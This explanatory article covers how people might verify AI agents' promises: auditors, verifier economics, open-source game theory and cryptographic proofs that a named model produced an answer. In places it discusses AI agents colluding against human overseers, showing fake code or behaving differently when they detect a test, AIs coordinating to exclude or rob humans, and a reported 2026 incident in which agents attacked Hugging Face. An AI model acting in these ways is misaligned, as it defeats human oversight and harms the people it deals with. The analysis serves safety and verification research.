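# Delegated verification of AI agents' commitments: auditors, cryptographic proofs and verifier models

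## What it takes to verify an AI agent's commitment

Delegated verification means relying on another party or a mechanism to check a claim that one cannot check oneself. House buyers do this when they hire a surveyor, and shareholders do it when they rely on an auditor's opinion. The same need now arises with AI agents, which are systems that use a large language model to plan a task, act, observe the result and plan again. Companies first used these agents internally. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how agents are beginning to deal with other organisations' agents, and in some cases with unknown counterparties on the open internet.

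A commitment is a promise by an agent, or a constraint placed on it, about what it will do later. Suppose an agent working for an unfamiliar company offers to do a small-firm owner's bookkeeping for $10,000 a year less than she pays now. It needs her customer files, and it promises to show them to nobody and to delete them in December. If it breaks the promise, the leak will cost her $100,000. To reassure her, the company offers to let her see the model's weights, the program code and a signed copy of the promise.

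### What the owner could read

Weights are the numbers that make up a language model, usually many billions of them. Training adjusts them little by little so that the model gets better at continuing text. To produce the next fragment of a word, a computer turns the text so far into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and picks a fragment from the resulting probabilities. Whether the agent deletes files in December depends on all the weights together and on the text it is processing at the time. No single weight holds a rule about it. An expert is therefore only somewhat better placed than the owner to check what the agent will do. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, assumes that such agents are not formally verifiable and may produce arbitrary output.

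The code around the model is easier to understand. Reid and colleagues divide it into a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which gives the model tools and memory. A programmer could read this code to learn which files the agent can reach and whether a person has to approve a payment, but not what the model will ask the tools to do. Reading code is a weak safeguard even when no model is involved. In 2016 investors put money into The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone could inspect it. Within months attackers found a flaw in how it paid out money and drained about $50 million.

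A signed statement is a message with an attached number that only the holder of a secret key could have computed. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. They can't tell from the signature whether the agent will keep its promise, because a dishonest agent can sign one as easily as an honest agent can.

### Four questions

To rely on the promise, the owner needs to know which system is running, what it will do, whether it will stay the same system, and whether the specification (the precise statement of what to check) matches what the parties meant. Even a very good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

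The company might show an auditor a careful model and then run a cheaper one on the owner's files. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes to catch such a switch by replay, in which a checker runs the certified model on the recorded input with the same settings and compares the two outputs. If a substitute has at most a probability q of passing one check, it has at most a probability qⁿ of passing n independent checks. With q = 1/2 and ten checks, that is less than one in a thousand. The record of the input has to be genuine, so in this scheme the sender signs it. Even if all this works, the owner learns which model has her files but not whether it will delete them.

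Prediction is much harder than identification. Tests only sample an agent's behaviour, but its promise also covers untested situations, such as a stranger offering it money for the files. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, want certificates for agents to contain only claims that current science can support, and they doubt that it can yet put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. They note that a customer who cannot judge how reliable a programming agent is in general can still run software to check the code it delivers. The bookkeeping agent's promise is harder to check because nobody can inspect every place where a copy of a customer file might be.

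Over a year, the company may update the agent's model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools, and the agent's memory fills up. Chan and colleagues note that a claim about an agent's future behaviour could go out of date the longer the agent operates, and they leave open when someone should revoke it.

Finally, the agent might delete the files but keep detailed notes on every customer. A checker looking only for the files would approve. Software has failed this way on a much larger scale. Terra was a blockchain project whose coin was meant to stay at one dollar through an automatic exchange with a second coin. In 2022 holders lost confidence, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week, although the program had no bug. A proof that the code matched its specification would not have prevented the loss. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which reports on AI agents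 that wrote software together with machine-checked proofs of its correctness, warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. It recommends trusting no agent by default and checking every proof mechanically. That leaves a few tools and the specifications to be trusted, and the paper says the specifications "are where human attention now belongs".

### What a verifier changes

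In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on another, the agent (not necessarily an AI), who knows more and may want something different. The owner has this problem with the bookkeeping agent. If she hires a verifier to check the agent (a person, an institution, a program or a model), she has the same problem with the verifier. It may be careless or lack the necessary skill, or the company may be paying it.

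Relying on a verifier instead of the agent can still be worthwhile, because people have more ways to hold a verifier to account. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes human trust as growing out of social relationships, institutional ties and the legal consequences of a breach. Nobody can shame or imprison an AI agent, or fine it in any meaningful way, but a court can fine an auditing firm. A verifier can also spread its costs over many customers, which helps because people left to themselves tend to skimp on checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models users who each decide how far to rely on AI, and finds that delegation that suits each user can create a prisoner's dilemma that degrades their shared standards.

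How reliable a verifier must be depends on what the owner stands to gain or lose. Suppose that 80% of the agents that make such offers would keep their word, and that a kept bargain gains the owner $10,000 while a broken one costs her $100,000. If she accepts with confidence p that the agent will keep its word, her average result in thousands of dollars is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 100/110, or about 90.9%. At 80% she would lose $12,000 on average, so she should refuse unless the verifier can raise her confidence above 90.9%.

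Now she hires a verifier that passes 95% of honest agents and 10% of dishonest ones. The second figure is its false-pass rate, the rate at which it approves false claims. Out of 1,000 offers, 800 come from honest agents and 200 from dishonest ones, so the verifier passes 760 honest agents and 20 dishonest ones. A pass therefore raises her confidence that an agent is honest to 760/780, or 97.4%, and she should accept. Over the thousand offers she gains 760 × 10 − 20 × 100 = 5,600, so the check is worth up to 5.6 per offer to her, more than half of the 10 she gains from a kept bargain.

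Suppose instead that the company has bought the verifier, which now passes 60% of dishonest agents. It approves 760 honest agents and 120 dishonest ones. A pass raises her confidence that an agent is honest from 80% to 760/880, or 86.4%, but accepting would still lose her 5 on average, so she should refuse.

The break-even false-pass rate is 38%, which lies between the two cases. An owner who cannot tell which of the two verifiers she has hired can still act on a pass if she thinks the chance of it being the bought one is below 56%. Both thresholds depend on how much a broken promise costs. If it cost 1,000 instead of 100, the highest tolerable false-pass rate would fall to 3.8%, and even the honest verifier's rate would be too high.

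How much a pass tells her also depends on who makes the offers. If only half of the agents were honest, a pass from the honest verifier would leave her only 90.5% confident, just short of what she needs. Certification can itself lower the share of honest agents. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One investigation found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the seal was most valuable to operators with the most to hide.

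Every check relies on a trust anchor, which is a person, institution or mechanism that the check does not itself verify. A check by a hired verifier relies on the verifier's honesty and skill, and a second verifier hired to check the first would need checking too. Technical schemes also have trust anchors. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that checks based on special hardware shift trust to the manufacturers. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the parties trust a small proof checker, some open software and the descriptions of the world that the agent's tools supply.

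### The worry about exclusion

The owner who rightly refuses all 1,000 unverified offers gives up 800 good ones. Another AI agent that could easily tell which promises were sound would take those 800 and gain 10 on each. If AI agents can verify one another but humans cannot verify them, AI agents may make the best bargains with each other, without humans.

An older debate about law and superhuman machines depends on this difference. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether humans and robots live under a law both can accept. He compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. With little work left to sell, they will mainly want their hosts to obey the law and leave their property alone. Hanson argued that humans can live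 long and well on their savings if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans. Readers asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and whether any such law could survive a concentration of power.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, quoted that passage and disputed its premise. Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, thinks it likely that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans do, and on a larger scale. For example, two AIs could merge. They would agree on a compromise between their utility functions, the rules that score outcomes by how much each AI wants them, then build a successor that pursues the compromise and hand over their resources to it. Each would verify that the other had done the same. AIs that can do this don't need law to keep the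 peace among themselves, so they have no reason to maintain a law that also happens to protect humans. Dai concluded that working to preserve today's legal institutions for Hanson's purpose would probably be futile. He also saw a problem for safety research, because an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that doesn't. This safeguard might therefore leave it unable to coordinate, and so uncompetitive.

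Hanson replied under the post that the claim seemed implausible on its face. He had argued earlier that even agents with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. Dai answered that designers can search a far wider range of minds than evolution has, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than people, and that competition will favour them. Others objected that a neural network may contain no utility function that anyone could isolate and merge. Dai's sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, doesn't rely on such a function. It argues that copies of a single AI, all loyal to the same person, could run large parts of an economy and would have little to negotiate about.

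Dai thought that a lack of enforcement was a bigger obstacle to cooperation than haggling over how to divide the gains, which one reader suspected was the real obstacle. In Dai's example, country A has a 90% chance of defeating country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die that gives A the same 90% chance of winning. But if nothing binds A to the result, A can attack after losing the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%. B is therefore better off not rolling unless it can rely on A's commitment to accept the result.

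It is not obvious that AI agents will have such commitments. Software that can copy itself anywhere may escape punishment more easily than a person can. Reading another agent's code builds trust only if that code actually governs the agent, and an agent that plans to cheat has a strong reason to show fake code. Game theorists who study programs that read each other's code before cooperating assume that the code shown is real.

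*Might law save us from uncaring AI* defends Hanson's position more fully than he did. It describes law as a standing promise by a very large group to side with the victim whenever a smaller group attacks someone. Two things keep the promise stable without relying on kindness. Anyone who plots to rob a minority has to recruit a majority before somebody reports the plot. Each recruit also has to consider that a majority which has robbed one minority may rob another, perhaps the recruit's own. The main danger the essay identifies is an obvious dividing line in society, because then everybody can guess who will side with whom and nobody needs to plot.

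Easy verification among AI agents would undercut this defence. Plotters who could verify each other's intentions would have little to fear from informers, and they could bind themselves to stop after robbing the humans. Being able to verify agents' promises but not humans' would itself create the kind of dividing line the essay warns against. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) raises a related worry based on biology: reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, so AIs might keep cooperating with each other after humans are no longer useful to them.

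Present-day agents are a long way from merging, or even from trusting each other because they have verified each other's code. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents played a series of puzzle games in which checking a partner's answer cost a coin and skipping the check risked a fatal mistake. They checked a partner with a clean record far less than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. One agent explained that games 3 to 10 had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". A track record has the same weakness for AI agents as it does for humans, since a partner can behave well for ten games and cheat in the eleventh.

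## Programs that read each other's code before they cooperate

A partner's code might show what it will do in situations its track record doesn't cover. Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's code before they act, and is the main source of the idea that AI agents could trust each other's promises more easily than people can. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, claims that programs can be transparent to one another in a way humans cannot, and can therefore cooperate where classical game theory predicts they won't. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind, but only for programs a few lines long.

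### The Prisoner's Dilemma with programs

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
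| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get nothing, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Promising to cooperate doesn't help, because whoever made the promise still gains 1 by breaking it.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the other's source code and then picks an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but there are now others that are better for both players, because a player who changes their own program may also change what the other program does.

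The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, character for character, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. A player who replaces one of them with any other program faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. But CliqueBot compares only the text of the programs. If one programmer renames a variable or adds a space, two programs that do exactly the same thing will defect against each other, so two companies would have to agree on every character beforehand.

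### Cooperation by proof

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all texts of up to k characters for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022, *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*). It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Every line of a formal proof follows from axioms or earlier lines by fixed rules, so a simple program can check it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so its false-pass rate is zero.

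DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that it will, and defects against one that always defects, because there is no such proof. The budget k has to be large enough to fit the proof. With k = 10, even the most obvious fact about an opponent takes too many characters to prove.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it may seem that the reasoning can never get started, both searches will run out, and both programs will defect. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both programs would defect.

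The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. For two DupocBots, take the statement "both programs cooperate". Their code guarantees that a short enough proof of this statement would make it true, since both programs would find the proof and cooperate. So the proof exists. Critch and colleagues outline how to build it:

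1. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose S has a proof. The proof system can then also prove that S has a proof, and these two facts together give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Programs that find a proof of cooperation cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S states, and steps 1 to 3 have just proved it.
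4. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

This argument avoids the endless chain of one program reasoning about the other's reasoning about the first. Mihály Bárász and colleagues used Löb's theorem in 2014 for idealised programs with unlimited time, and Critch later proved a version for programs that search only for proofs of up to k characters.

The same argument can also produce defection. Two CupodBots ("cooperate unless proof of defection") with large budgets defect against each other, because finding a proof of defection would make each of them defect. This happens even though CupodBot seems more lenient than DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so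 the two must play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates and loses out.

If a program searches for a proof by trying texts in alphabetical order, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and his co-authors point out that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, but then somebody has to write that proof for those particular programs. Duclaux and colleagues consider the full search impractical and never ran it. They proved what the programs would do, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed each result. The Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust those agents.

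The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. DupocBot may need to prove that another program's search will find nothing, and such a proof can be longer than the search budget. Whether it fits within the budget is an open problem in logic, and the outcomes of two pairings in the team's main experiment depend on the answer.

The alternative to proof is simulation, in which a program runs its opponent's code to see what it does. Two programs that simulate each other would never stop, because each simulation would start another. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that this chain eventually ends if the program has a small chance, at each level, of cooperating without running a simulation.

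### Seeing only part of the other program

Real agents will rarely see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency. Each program receives a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called caution. Transparency ranges from 0, where the program learns nothing about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces, and measures the share of the uncertainty about that identity that this information removes.

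The main experiment used a library of eight small programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. With full transparency, some equilibria led to full cooperation, others led to full defection, and in one the players cooperated with probability 11/18. DupocBot appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. The team also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation.

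When the researchers lowered transparency, cooperation ended abruptly. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold dropped to 0.14, or to 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency.

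These thresholds apply to eight hand-picked programs that all the players know about, so they are not a reason to expect real agents to start trusting each other at 7% transparency. They also depend on one answer to the open problem in logic. If the other answer is correct, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The team studied the question because cooperation between AI agents can also mean collusion against the humans overseeing them.

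A theorem in the same paper is more useful for judging real agents. If each player can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, transparency achieves nothing, however much the programs reveal. The outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing an agent from outside has the same weakness, because an agent that can tell test questions from real ones can behave differently on the real ones.

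### Language models as readers of code

Early attempts to write programs that could analyse any opponent had little success. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

Language models are better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict. Newer models would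 probably score higher.

Even a reader that passed 88% of honest agents and 12% of dishonest ones would help the small-firm owner who is considering the bookkeeping agent, if she could use it on that agent. Of her 1,000 offers, it would pass 704 honest agents and 24 dishonest ones, so a pass would raise her confidence that the agent is honest to 96.7%, above the 90.9% she needs. But those 239 programs weren't written to fool a language model, and a company that wanted to cheat her could test versions of its code on the same model until one passed.

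Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and then wrote a new one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that reciprocated their opponent's behaviour. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they largely relied on the history of play instead.

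Whether honesty survived in the long run depended on the game. In a model of which types of agent would spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, plain payoff-maximisers displaced both.

Glass replaced code with short strategy documents written in ordinary language. In his game, one player, the dictator, reads the other player's strategy and either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. The best of nine strategies was to share with exactly those players who would share back, which scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking scored 40.4. Two other models gave the same ruling in 79 and 78 of the 81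 cases.

When two players would each share only if the other does, their documents allow either both to share or both to take. The model acting as referee chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the referee rather than to the strategies. His players also cannot break their word, because the referee's ruling determines their moves. Outside the game, somebody would have to make an agent act on its document.

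### Does this work for present-day agents?

In all these experiments, players read the text that decides each other's actions. But most of what decides a language-model agent's actions is in its weights, which other AIs can't read either. Lin, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) that feeding one network's weights into another would take a prohibitive amount of computing and would reveal little, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. They instead have agents act through readable code, which a language model rewrites in response to the partner's code. This worked in simple coordination games and a cooperative grid game, where there is less to gain from cheating than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

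No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will cooperate. DupocBot avoids this problem by defecting whenever it can't find a proof, even against a complicated program that would have cooperated. A large neural network would be extremely hard to prove anything about. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much remains to be done before their theory covers language models. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes internally, will eventually help.

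Two copies of the same language model could imitate CliqueBot by checking that their weights match, but a match would not guarantee cooperation. A match is enough for CliqueBot because its code contains the rule that it cooperates with copies of itself. No one can point to such a rule in a language model's weights, and two copies working for different owners under different instructions may behave quite differently.

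Even if an agent's code is readable, the company operating it may be running a different program on its server. In principle, another agent could examine the server and read the program from its memory, but few companies would allow that, and large models run on many chips at once. The agent could instead replay the company's logs. This may show that the promised program ran, but not that nothing else ran alongside it, such as a second program copying the customer files. To leave no capacity for a second program, the agent could require the other side to use all its spare computing power on a pointless calculation. This works only if the agent knows how much computing power the other side has, and if the other side has no faster way of doing the calculation.

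None of these checks requires an AI checker. Hardware that signs a report of the code it has loaded is a more practical answer, and humans can use it too. Without a link like this between the code shown and the code running, the theorem about undetectable changes applies, and reading the code gives no reason to cooperate.

The advantage that AI agents are supposed to have over humans is currently small. They can read short programs faster than most people and fairly accurately when nobody is trying to mislead them. Cooperation by proof exists as theorems about tiny programs, and it is a conjecture that large models will be able to prove things about one another.

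Agents may still cooperate without verifying anything. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for other agents, which looked irrational for each one individually. Humans could be shut out of such cooperation even if AI agents had no special ability to verify promises.

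### Could a human take part?

A program can search through billions of possible proofs for a person who couldn't do it herself. DupocBot is only a few lines long, and its guarantee against exploitation is the same no matter who submits it. Its owner wouldn't need to understand the other side's program, but she would have to trust the proof checker, the machine running it and whoever confirmed that the few lines do what she wants.

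Even simpler programs do reasonably well. TitForTatBot, one of the eight programs in the Duclaux library, plays whatever its opponent would play against a program that always cooperates. It achieves mutual cooperation with DupocBot, CupodBot, the always-cooperating program and a copy of itself, and only one of the eight programs exploits it. The always-cooperating program also gets cooperation from DupocBot, but three other programs exploit it. Simplicity helps because DupocBot cooperates only with programs whose cooperation is easy to prove. If AI agents adopted rules like DupocBot's, a human with a short, clear program would be a better partner for them than another AI with a tangled one. Glass's game is open to even more people, since anyone who can write a paragraph can enter it.

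Critch and colleagues suggest something similar for human institutions. Two organisations inspect each other's rules, staff and culture, and each adopts a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. They then sign a joint statement, with no penalties attached, predicting that both will cooperate. If this works, it is because each side can read the statement and conclude that the other is about to cooperate, which is the same circular reasoning that two DupocBots use. The method depends on accurate inspections, and organisations too can hide things from inspectors.

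The owner is limited mainly by what a program can carry out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program itself makes the move. A program could also hold a payment and release it once a condition is met, so she could put that part of a bargain in code. But a program that deletes her files can delete only the copies it can reach, and a proof about that program would not cover any others.

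## Cryptographic proofs that a named model gave the answer

An AI company's answer doesn't show which model wrote it. Cryptographers are developing proofs that a company could attach to an answer to show that a particular model produced it from a given prompt. The proof identifies the model by its fingerprint, a short value computed from the weights and published in advance. Unlike replay, in which a checker runs the model again, checking a proof doesn't require a copy of the weights or a computer powerful enough to run them.

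*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) strictly defines the claim that a named model gave an answer, because a looser definition would allow cheating. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A company that controlled the random numbers could rerun the model until it got an answer it liked, so in Sable those numbers depend on a number the customer supplies. The claim also includes the rule for when an answer ends. Otherwise the company could leave out the last sentence of a genuine answer and pass off the rest as complete.

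### Turning a model into equations

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Proof systems arrange the hashes in a tree by hashing small blocks of data, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. A prover can then reveal a single block and show that it belongs to the fingerprint by supplying one more hash for each level of the tree, which comes to 30 hashes for a billion blocks.

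The next step is to change the model's arithmetic. Computers normally run language models with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a real server, the order can depend on how many requests are being processed together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out that running the same request twice often gives different results, even without tampering.

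A proof needs a single correct result, so Solberg rewrites the model as a function on integers. Every weight becomes an integer between −127 and 127 with a scale factor attached, lookup tables replace functions such as the exponential, and a fixed rule determines all rounding.

Each step of the calculation then becomes an equation or a check that a number is in a permitted range. To prove that 29/8 rounds to 4, for example, the prover shows that 29 + 4 − 8 × 4 = 1 lies between 0 and 7. The wrong answer 3 would give 9, which is outside the range. The equations use arithmetic modulo a prime number, about 2.1 billion in Sable, so only the remainder after division by that prime counts. This makes proving faster, but an equation could hold for the remainders and be false for the numbers themselves. Solberg rules this out by proving an upper limit for every quantity.

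One request of 16,384 tokens to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, produces roughly 600 billion intermediate values. To avoid checking each equation that relates these values separately, the verifier multiplies the error in each equation by a random factor and asks the prover to show that the results add up to zero. If even one equation is wrong, the sum is almost certainly not zero.

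### Checking a sum without adding it up

The prover now has to convince the verifier of the value of an enormous sum. It can do this with the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992. A small example is the sum of the function g(x, y) = 3 + 2x + y + 4xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The function's four values are 3, 4, 5 and 10, so the sum is 22. The arithmetic is modulo 101, although no number here reaches 101.

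1. The prover claims that the sum is 22. It adds up the values over y, leaves x open, and sends the result, 7 + 8x. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that 7 + 15 = 22.
2. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and 100 for x, say 5. At that point the prover's formula gives 47.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 13 + 21y. The verifier checks that y = 0 and y = 1 give 13 + 34 = 47.
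4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 76. The verifier calculates g(5, 3) for itself, also gets 76, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 23. The true formula, 7 + 8x, would show that this is false, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 8 + 7x. The two lines meet only at x = 1. At x = 5 the false line gives 43 instead of 47, and the prover needs another false formula to support the 43, such as 13 + 17y. At y = 3 that gives 64, but the verifier calculates 76 and rejects the claim. A false claim passes only if the verifier happens to pick a point where a false line meets the true one. The chance of that is at most 1 in 101 per round, or about 2% over both rounds.

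Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, although adding four numbers directly would have been quicker. The verifier must then evaluate the function at a single random point. For a language model, this requires weights and intermediate values that the verifier doesn't have. The prover supplies them, and it cannot adjust them to suit the random numbers because it had to fix them in hash trees beforehand. To make spot checks of those trees effective, Sable first stretches each column of numbers to twice its length so that any two different columns disagree in at least half of their positions.

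The soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes all the checks. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, treating the hash function as perfectly random. In practice, the prover gets the numbers for the checks by hashing its own messages instead of receiving them from a verifier. This lets anyone check the finished proof later, but it also lets a cheating prover retry in private. Even with 2⁶⁰ hash calculations, a cheating prover would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³, or about one in nine trillion.

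### Keeping the weights secret

Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Each proof reveals the stretched weight columns at 153 random positions, and anyone who knows half the positions in a column can calculate the rest. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the whole model.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The prover does this by mixing random numbers into the data before hashing it and masking its later messages without affecting the verifier's checks. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, hides a model's weights this way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and an accompanying technical paper introduced it. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for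 each token.

A FlashProve fingerprint can hide the weights for only about 16 million requests. The company then has to prepare a new one, which takes another 39 minutes of computing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the proof doesn't hide the model's architecture and that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

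### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with up to 13 billion weights. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply with an existing method would take about 23 days, and that checking the proof would take another 18. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues put the typical overhead of full cryptographic proofs at a thousand times the original computation or more (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, 2026).

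The latest systems are much faster. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve processes that many tokens in about nine seconds when it handles many requests together. The table combines Solberg's measurements with those in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

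| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| **Speed on one graphics processor** | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | about 110 tokens per second |
| **Cost compared with inference** | 41 to 50 times | about 72 to 94 times |
| **Size of a proof** | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| **Time to check on one processor core** | 19 seconds | about 21 seconds |
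| **Longest text tested** | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| **What a proof checks by default** | the whole reply | one token |
| **Hides the weights** | no | yes |

The speeds in the table measure different things. FlashProve's figure counts all the text in a 1,024-token window, but by default the proof covers only one token, the model's top choice for the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that this made no measurable difference to the speed. However, this check accepts tokens that are not the model's top choice, within limits somebody has to set, and passing it does not establish how the text was produced. FlashProve also reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. For a single request, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method unrelated to Meta's model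 of the same name, reports 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt.

The proofs can also reduce accuracy, because a company can prove only what the integer version of its model would answer and so has to serve that version to its customers. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's integer version has the same top choice as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions. The different answers are not necessarily much worse. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. Ticong reports that the FlashProve researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary inference against their integer model, and that none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest company that ran the ordinary model could therefore fail the strict check. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove ordinary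 floating-point answers without changing how a company runs its model. That would remove the problem, but the claim is very new and comes from a single independent researcher.

At public prices for graphics processors, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If the bookkeeping agent made about 430 such requests a day and the company passed on the cost of proving them all, the proofs would use up the owner's saving of $10,000 a year.

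### Checking only a sample of the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. A language model consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. The company fixes all these numbers in a hash tree. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer and recalculates its number from its inputs, then does the same for one of those inputs, chosen at random, and so on back to the prompt.

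Picking isolated units at random would have been simpler, but most of those checks would pass a false answer, because in the team's experiments the differences between two models usually showed up only in the late layers. A path from the output back to the prompt has to go through the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the company can't invent.

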